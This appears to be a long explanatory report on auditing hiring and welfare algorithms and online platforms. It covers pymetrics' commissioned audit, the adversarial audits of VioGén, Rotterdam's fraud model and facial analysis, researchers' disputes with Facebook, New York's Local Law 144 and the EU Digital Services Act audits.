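Under the contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments. It could read any publication 30 days in advance and ask the researchers to remove proprietary information. It could also start fixing problems and have the fixes recorded in the report. It could not edit the findings or otherwise limit their publication, and it could share the final report only with the text unchanged. Wilson also had to sign an agreement not to work for a competitor.

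The contract allowed pymetrics to make its last payment up to 30 days after the project ended, while the final report was due within 60 days. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues say they received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold the fee over a bad result. The arrangement does not protect any future work, however. The researchers considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent that excluded auditors without other funding and exploited graduate students.

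The audit tested pymetrics's claim that its process produced models meeting the four-fifths rule. pymetrics has applicants play online games, then compares their results with those of an employer's existing staff. The researchers read the source code and checked whether it calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly, whether it used race or sex to train the models, and whether human error could let an unfair model through. They also posed as a dishonest client and tried to get a biased model past the checks, for example by supplying data that overrepresented white men. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

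The attacks failed. The researchers found that Black players tended to have more missing game data, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the typical value for all players. This could have distorted the fairness test, so they tried six other methods, but none made a substantial difference to whether the model passed. They concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to a long list of limits.

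The researchers had agreed to some of those limits with pymetrics, promising not to question its choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the paper they wrote with pymetrics employees, gives a legal reason for leaving out combined groups. pymetrics was interested in studying them, but regulators did not recognise those categories, so choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have exposed the company to legal disputes.

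The auditors' expertise also limited what they tested. Because they were computer scientists, they did not test whether the games predicted job performance. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel "entirely qualified" to judge methods from cognitive science. Critics objected to the missing test and to the study's funding.

### What happened to real applicants

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on people who had played the games and volunteered their race and sex. Wilson and colleagues warned that these people might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. pymetrics said it retested models each year after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

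Later research suggests the omission mattered. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants. The resulting ratio of 0.90 is a comfortable pass and matches the reassuring result pymetrics's own researchers had published.

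US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data to test. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Pooling the jobs had hidden these disparities, much as combining Black and white women hides the gap in the worked example.

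The study is limited because only 40% of applicants reported their race, and because the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, although some employers used the scores differently. The study also does not show that the Northeastern team made a mistake. A model can pass a test on past players, as the team said, and still produce unequal results among the people who apply for a particular job. But an employer who took "passed" to mean that hiring with pymetrics would meet the four-fifths rule could have been wrong.

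### Audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu use "audit-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", for audits that give false assurance that a company complies with laws or norms. Such audits let the company claim credit without doing the work. Goodman and Trehu recommend asking who conducted an audit, what it covered, why the company wanted it and how the auditor did it.

An audit that harshly criticizes a company can still be audit-washing. One example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaign groups. The auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", but they looked only at the United States, at a time when Facebook's record abroad was under heavy scrutiny. Facebook's chief operating officer said the company would not make every change they proposed.

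The charge applies more to HireVue's publicity than to ORCAA's work. HireVue called the audited use representative, although ORCAA had warned that it might not be, and restricted access to the document containing the warning. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing undermined the whole field. Still, HireVue did not have to commission an audit, and it changed how it handled short answers afterward.

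The charge is weaker in pymetrics's case, because the Northeastern team tested a specific claim against an outside standard, kept its methods secret from the client and published what the audit excluded. The weak point is the word "passed", which is easier to repeat than the pages of limits attached to it. For example, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises the answers as showing "an adherence to accountability" by pymetrics. That is a much broader conclusion than compliance with one rule, though the paper also quotes the auditors' caveat.

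Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, rejects the label "audit" in both cases. He told HR Brew that such work was "a consulting gig" because it lacked independent standards and certified practitioners, and its results went back to the company. His objection about standards is less convincing for pymetrics, since the four-fifths rule came from federal agencies. But pymetrics had 30 days to respond to problems before the researchers could publish them.

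### The case for narrow questions

A narrow audit is often the only kind anyone can afford or carry out well. The Northeastern audit cost more than $100,000 and tested one company's claim about one product. Checking whether the games predicted job performance would have required other specialists and, ideally, years of data on the people employers hired.

A precise question also makes an audit easier to check. Wilson and colleagues could show that the code calculated the ratio correctly, but no comparable test exists for whether a hiring tool is "ethical". *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* attributes much of the audit's success to pymetrics having already documented practices that outsiders could test objectively. Clear criteria may also leave auditors less room for unconscious bias.

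Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology policy, told HR Brew that waiting a decade or two for a better definition of a good audit would be a mistake when the four-fifths rule was "good enough for right now". ORCAA's Jacob Appel blamed the dispute over HireVue partly on the lack of legal requirements. He told VentureBeat that companies should have to disclose audit reports, just as listed companies must disclose their accounts.

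These are good reasons to ask a narrow question, but they don't justify letting the client choose it. If pymetrics had offered the Northeastern team its records of real applicants instead of its test procedure, the audit might have cost no more and could have reached a less favourable result. The cost of a broad audit also doesn't excuse a client for describing a narrow one as broad. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most advanced AI companies, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Similar levels for audits of hiring tools would help an employer see how thorough an audit was, but the employer would still need a list of what it left out.

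## Audits by journalists, academics and campaign groups without the company's consent

Auditors working without a company's consent have no client to narrow the question, but they must gather their own evidence. The company may block or sue them for collecting data, so their findings depend on what they can get.

### How outsiders get evidence

| Method | How it works | What it can establish | What it usually cannot establish |
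|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts and test queries | Auditors pose as users or software developers and feed the system inputs they control | Whether changing an input changes the output; error rates on a chosen test set | How often real users meet the problem, or what causes it |
| Scraping | A program copies material from web pages in bulk | What a platform displays publicly, and how much of it | What individual users see in personalised feeds |
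| Donated data | Volunteers install a browser add-on that copies what a platform shows them | What some real users see | What everyone else sees, because volunteers are rarely typical |
| Freedom of information requests | Auditors ask a public body for documents, code or test results | How officials designed, tested and used a system | Anything officials withhold, and most of what private companies hold |
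| Interviews with affected people | Auditors ask people how the system treated them | How the system works in practice, including errors in the information fed into it | Error rates, or whether the software caused the problem |
| Leaked or disclosed code and models | Auditors read the code or run the model themselves | Which inputs the system uses and how each one changes the result | Whether the results were right, unless auditors also have records of what happened later |

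AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, used donated data to study how Instagram chooses what to show people. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that copied posts from their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures presenting their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook, Instagram's owner, denied both claims. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that this was not a precise audit of the algorithm. The add-on recorded which posts reached the volunteers but not how Instagram chose them.

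### VioGén: an audit without the ministry's data

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports her partner or former partner will be attacked again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software then adds up their weights and puts the case in one of five bands, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The band determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers can raise it but not lower it, and according to a 2014 study they left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

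Eticas, an organisation that also audits algorithms for paying clients, first tried to work with the ministry. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) says Eticas approached officials in 2018 but got a meeting only with help from a member of Congress. It then offered a free, confidential internal audit, which officials liked but never took up. Eticas also never got the data it requested, which the developers had used to build and validate the system. Most published studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop it. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence.

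The team interviewed 31 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two representatives of the foundation. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Police often ask the questions just after an attack, when a woman may be in shock. One interviewee had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About 35% of the women said nobody had told them their risk score. The women came through the foundation's network, and Eticas warns that its findings do not generalise. Even a few such accounts can show that bad information gets into the system, but not how often.

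Eticas also analysed public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. In the regions that use VioGén, 126 of these women had reported the man to the police. Of those, 55 had received a protection order and 71 had not. Eticas counted the 71 as "false negatives", cases in which VioGén had missed the danger.

But the records did not contain VioGén scores. Judges decide on protection orders, so a woman could have had a high score and no order, or a low score and an order. Eticas acknowledges that the data reflect judges' decisions as well as the algorithm's, but still concludes that the system "systematically assigned lower risk scores" to murdered women without children.

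The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Among the women killed, 48 of 100 mothers had received an order, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. Eticas calls this a 44% difference, but that figure is relative to the overall rate, and the gap is 19 percentage points. It is not statistically significant (z = 1.63), and it would have almost disappeared if four more of the 21 women without children had received orders.

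Eticas's claim about funding is better supported, but it overstates the evidence. VioGén's developers had written that they set the boundaries between risk bands partly to match the resources available for protection. Eticas concluded that funding cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of effective protection. But the published boundaries are fixed scores, and the share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021. The documents show that resources influenced the design, but they don't show that scores change with the budget.

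The ministry could have settled the main question by matching its scores to the homicide records. Because it refused, Eticas had to use a proxy, and the ministry could not rebut the findings without releasing the data.

### Rotterdam: an audit with the model itself

The reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had far better evidence. Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score about 30,000 people on benefits. The model combined 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Each year, the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

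Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, spent two years obtaining the system. Lighthouse Reports (2023) says the wider project involved more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam first released the source code, a list of the variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model.

Rotterdam withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each variable, but the code behind the charts contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the reporters to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters kept the data for their analysis and decided to delete it after publication. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that Rotterdam disclosed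 more than most municipalities do, even without counting the accidental release.

With the model and the data, the reporters could run experiments that Eticas could not. They first compared how often different groups scored above a high-risk threshold, set at the top 10% of scores in the training data. Then they tested the effect of individual traits. For sex, for example, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores had to come from that change.

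Lighthouse Reports found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the threshold when nothing else differed. Poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented among high scorers by a factor of nearly 1.7, but having one child, tested alone, raised the likelihood of a high score by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the apparent effect of parenthood therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share. Comparing groups from outside would probably have missed this.

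A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as one of a single Dutch man. The reporters built their profiles partly from traits they already knew would raise the score, so the figure compares people near opposite ends of the scale and does not measure the average penalty for being a migrant or a mother.

The city also withheld the labels showing which people in the training data had broken the rules. Without them, the reporters could not tell whether groups with higher scores had committed more violations, or whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The training data were unrepresentative. About half the people had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, and only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have included about 880. The results apply only to the version of the model used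 in 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained it every year.

Other evidence made the model hard to defend even without the labels. In Rotterdam's own tests, it was only 50% better than random selection at finding violations. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own testing. The investigation did not stop the model, because the city had already paused it in 2021 after criticism from government-backed auditors, according to the WIRED story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

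### Whether naming companies makes them improve

The best-known evidence that adversarial audits change products comes from facial analysis. In the 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photographs of parliamentarians, chosen to balance sex and skin type, and queried the programs as an ordinary software developer would. All three programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

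*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which sells Face++), the three companies named in the first audit, and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, May 2017 | Gap between best and worst groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
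| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program still misclassified 31.4% of these women but no lighter-skinned men.

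The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their programs in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them. Buolamwini also co-wrote the first audit, so she was measuring the success of her own work.

The audit very likely caused at least some of the improvement. The named companies improved most on the group it had highlighted and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, for whom error rates were already very low. All three released new versions within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft cited the audit when they did. Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, because none would want to be the last to fix the problem.

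The improvement was narrow, however. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs, many of them on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the program. To fix the bias that auditors had measured, IBM also built a new collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people in the photographs had not agreed to be used in facial recognition research, so the fix created a privacy problem, which the auditors had not measured.

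IBM repeated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the follow-up audit. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without an outside measurement, customers would have seen only the lower figure.

### Outsiders' own interests

An adversarial auditor has no client to lose, but it may have other reasons to slant its findings. A newsroom that has spent two years on records requests has little incentive to report that a model is fair. Donors may prefer findings that support their cause, and campaign groups need results that persuade lawmakers.

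Eticas sells audits and argues in its report that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén. It dated the report 8 March, International Women's Day. AlgorithmWatch received support for its Instagram project from the European Data Journalism Network and the Dutch foundation SIDN, and worked with newspapers that wanted stories. It then used its account of the dispute with Facebook to call for a data access law. None of this proves that either group distorted its findings, but it gives readers reason to check the strongest claims against the numbers.

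The choice of target can also mislead readers. Lighthouse Reports chose Rotterdam because, of the dozens of cities that reporters contacted, only Rotterdam provided that level of access, not because its model was unusual. The choice therefore gives no basis for concluding that Rotterdam treated people worse than other cities did. Officials elsewhere may also learn that Rotterdam got bad publicity after releasing its model, while cities that refused avoided it.

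Journalists looking for a newsworthy story sometimes choose harder targets. Lighthouse Reports, for example, later examined a model from Amsterdam, a city that had spent years trying to build an unbiased one.

Publication is the main safeguard for these audits because it lets readers check the work. Lighthouse Reports listed its study's limits, put its detailed results online and had ten outside experts review the method, although one worked for Amnesty and another for AlgorithmWatch. Readers can see the weakness in Eticas's comparison of women with and without children because Eticas printed the number of women in each group. HireVue's restrictions on its audit report made that kind of check harder.

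### Facebook and the browser add-ons

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

Facebook argued that it was protecting privacy. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote that the extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other information, including data about people who had never installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension and sent a formal letter that October. It had also offered them another set of advertising data, which they declined. The company had reason to be cautious about researchers. A Facebook spokesman noted, in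 a post quoted by Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, that the company had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer scraped user data in the name of research.

According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they took precautions against collecting users' names, ID numbers and friend lists, and that volunteers had chosen to take part. Tech Policy Press added that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public. A letter from Senator Warner's office (2021) cited reports that the alternative data covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out advertisements seen by fewer than 100 people. A researcher looking for small, tightly targeted campaigns would have needed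 those advertisements.

Facebook had also linked its decision to a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

AlgorithmWatch had a similar dispute over its Instagram project. It says that in May 2021 Facebook accused it of breaking the terms of service, which ban automated data collection, and warned of "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, so no court ruled on either side's arguments.

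The privacy argument was stronger against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU. NYU collected ads, which advertisers pay to have seen, but an Instagram feed contains pictures from people who never agreed to join a study, and a volunteer cannot consent for them. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and it published its code for others to check. That greatly reduces the risk, although the data still left the volunteer's browser. A company worried only about privacy could have asked for an independent check of the code. It was simpler for Facebook to invoke its terms of service, which it could change with 30 days' notice.

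X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for research criticising the platform. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive to defend. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025), an appeals court allowed X to continue suing the watchdog group Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. The court ruled only that the group had waited too long to try to stop the foreign cases. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars fighting X.

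### Legal access and protection

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets researchers propose their own questions, unlike the audits under Article 37, which the platforms commission themselves.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. For internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which can order the platform to provide it. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. The other route covers data already public on the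 platform and is also open to researchers at nonprofits. On both routes, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights.

These conditions answer some of Facebook's objections, because the regulator rather than the platform decides whether a project protects privacy well enough. They also require outsiders to disclose their funders. But a journalist with no research post cannot use this route to get internal data, and a regulator can reject a project that a newspaper would have started without asking for approval.

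The EU's Digital Services Act now covers at least one major AI product, ChatGPT, which the European Commission listed as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, explains that the Act has no separate category for large AI services. He describes a conference talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller presented Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

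Enforcement has been slow and contested. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The US government has said it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million fine on X for breaking the Act's transparency rules, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported.

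A right to data is different from protection for people who gather their own. Supporters of a "safe harbour" want companies or lawmakers to promise that researchers who test systems in good faith will not face lawsuits or lose their accounts. In the X case, the Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups argued more narrowly that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or win damages for harm to their reputation.

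Good faith is hard to define. One model comes from software security, where researchers warn a company privately, give it time to respond and then publish. *Gender Shades* did much the same, sending its results to the companies about seven weeks before they became public. A rule could also require researchers to collect as little personal data as possible and let an independent body inspect their tools. But if the company judged who met these conditions, it would regain much of the control that an adversarial audit is meant to avoid.

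Neither reform would have helped Eticas. Its problem was a ministry that would not release its data, rather than a threatened lawsuit, and Article 40 does not cover government ministries.

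## Audits that the law requires and the audited company pays for

Spain's Interior Ministry was free to decline Eticas's offer of an audit. A law can make audits mandatory, but legislators often still let the company choose the auditor and pay the fee, as New York City did for hiring software and the European Union did for the largest online platforms. Both laws require companies to publish at least some of the results, so a company cannot keep an unwelcome report entirely to itself.

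| | New York City, Local Law 144 | European Union, Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a company is covered | The employer, unless the city challenges it | The European Commission |
| Who hires and pays the auditor | Usually the employer or the software vendor | The platform |
| What the auditor checks | Whether selection rates or scores differ by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with dozens of legal duties |
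| Who sets the standard | The city chooses the measure but sets no pass mark | The Act sets it in general terms, and the platform proposes benchmarks |
| What the company must publish | A summary of the results | The report, with redactions where allowed, and the company's response |
| Highest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

### What New York requires of employers

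New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to help decide whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it will use the software. The notice must also explain what the software assesses and how to request an alternative.

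Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has helped develop, distribute or use the software, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either. Accepting a fee for the audit does not disqualify an auditor.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, but none of the three duties requires a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sued for discrimination.

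The rules also leave many choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and how to interpret the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that an audit can leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses this. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women in the first half of the year, then 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in the second. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80 over the whole year but 0.90 if the audit leaves out the first half. Readers of the summary would see that six months were missing but could not work out the full-year ratio.

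Such a narrow test is easy to automate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how Eticas collected audits done under the law and built software to help employers comply. Automation should make audits cheaper and leave less room for an auditor's bias. But it does not improve the underlying data, and the paper lists data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the law's problems.

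### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only when software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

An employer might rank applicants by a software score, an interview and their experience. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the law probably does not apply, although the score could still decide who gets a job.

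The employer is the first to judge whether the law covers its software, and it holds the evidence about how recruiters use the score. If an employer's website has no audit on it, the employer might not use such software, might have concluded that the law does not cover it, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders usually cannot tell which. They can count the published audits, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because they do not know how many employers should have published one.

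The law also gives an employer that suspects its software is biased an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply, because the employer would otherwise have to publish the evidence.

### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Rejected applicants cannot easily complain, because an employer that ignores the law probably has not told them about the software either.

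The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had reviewed 32 audits that companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, and one company's audit could contain several, but the gap is still good evidence that the department's reviews were superficial. Its staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

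An employer that broke one requirement for a whole year could in theory owe about $550,000, but the city was unlikely to notice. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring software where appropriate. These could help inspectors check an employer's claim that the law does not cover it, which they cannot do from published audits.

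DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor-supplied audit complies with the law. It also suggests having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but it could produce a second, private audit that is more candid than the public one.

New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) has since required a study of how these tools affect employees. Comparing selection rates would show only a small part of those effects.

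### The European rules

Platforms have less opportunity to exempt themselves from the Digital Services Act, because the Commission designates the services that need an audit. Each designated service must pay for one at least once a year. The audit covers duties that range from giving the authorities a contact point to assessing and reducing systemic risks.

In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the consultancy FTI declared that it met the Act's three main tests of an auditor's independence.

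- The auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not provide any in the 12 months afterwards.
- It cannot audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. One negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

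That rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. If an auditor checked 75 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, about 99% of platforms would fail overall. Failures tend to cluster on the same platforms, so the actual share is lower, but most platforms still fail.

### Who did the audits, and what they concluded

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI audited X.

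KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
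| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, one service, the adult site Stripchat, received a fully positive opinion. Auditors most often faulted platforms on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision, with 43% of opinions on that duty negative. Two designated platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

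KPMG describes the overall trend as steady improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, since platforms had a year to fix what the first auditors criticised. But the percentages for individual duties leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform's record can improve because an auditor stopped reaching a conclusion on a duty. Four of the 23 services were also new to the audits.

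The opinions are also hard to compare because auditors interpreted the same duties differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid content. The auditors found all eight compliant, though they seemed to differ in what they thought the law required and how carefully they checked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistencies in the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

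### What the auditors tested

Solarova and colleagues trace much of the problem to the methods of financial auditing. The accounting firms inspected documents, questioned managers and checked whether internal controls existed at a given moment. These methods can work for a ledger, which stays much the same until someone changes it. But a recommendation system responds to each user, so an auditor can read an accurate description of it and still not know what it shows a 14-year-old.

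A platform's own explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows those users, as many outside researchers already do.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY largely avoided interpreting the law when it audited Facebook. EY used the text of each duty verbatim as its criterion, sometimes adding Facebook's own definition. Under its contract with Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. But the Act relies on words such as "timely" and "frequently", which an auditor has to define before deciding whether a platform complies.

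Holznagel thinks one result was that EY missed a likely violation. The Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook did not keep users on that feed after they chose it, but EY did not mention the problem. In its audit of YouTube, EY also wrote that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms.

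FTI did somewhat better in its audit of X. It ran readability tests on X's terms of service and named the benchmark it used. It also tested X's claim that people could use its tool for reporting illegal content only from within the EU, and found that the tool worked worldwide, though this was not a violation.

### How X changed auditors

The most important gaps in the reports concern duties the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms, advised auditors in many cases not to give opinions on those duties. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok.

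The auditors' reason was that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. That is a fair reason for caution, but auditors rarely know everything that others know about a client. Holznagel argues that the Act gives them no right to skip duties and notes that EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suggests that auditors may also have wanted to avoid the legal or professional trouble they could face if the Commission later contradicted their opinion.

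FTI gave its opinion despite the coalition's position. It found that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it was the only first-round auditor to give a negative opinion on either duty. X had not properly examined how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not provide it.

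X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second audit it hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO followed the advice and gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation. For another 14 provisions, no relevant events had occurred, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures. BDO gave positive opinions on the remaining 51, some with comments.

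BDO still gave X a "negative" overall opinion because it could not judge the ten provisions, and added that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram, but the second-round reports on them contained no overall opinion. In all three cases the auditor left the most serious questions open, but a reader who saw only the overall opinions would conclude that X had done worse.

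X may have had other reasons to change firms. The Act does not require a company to keep its auditor, and some EU rules on other audits require companies to change auditors periodically. But X could have predicted that BDO would stay silent on these duties, and the independence rules did not prohibit it from choosing an auditor for that reason.

### Comparing auditors with the Commission

The Commission uses its own legal powers to investigate whether the platform meets some of the same duties, and the platform does not choose or pay it. Its findings should therefore be a useful check on the paid auditors.

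The clearest case is X. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million (*Commission Decision*, 2025) for misleading users with its "verified" badges, obstructing researchers' access to public data, and failing to maintain a proper public archive of advertisements. According to Slaughter and May's *X fined 120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*, the archive was slow and omitted details such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it. An auditor could have found many of the archive's flaws by searching it, but all three duties X broke were among those BDO had not tested.

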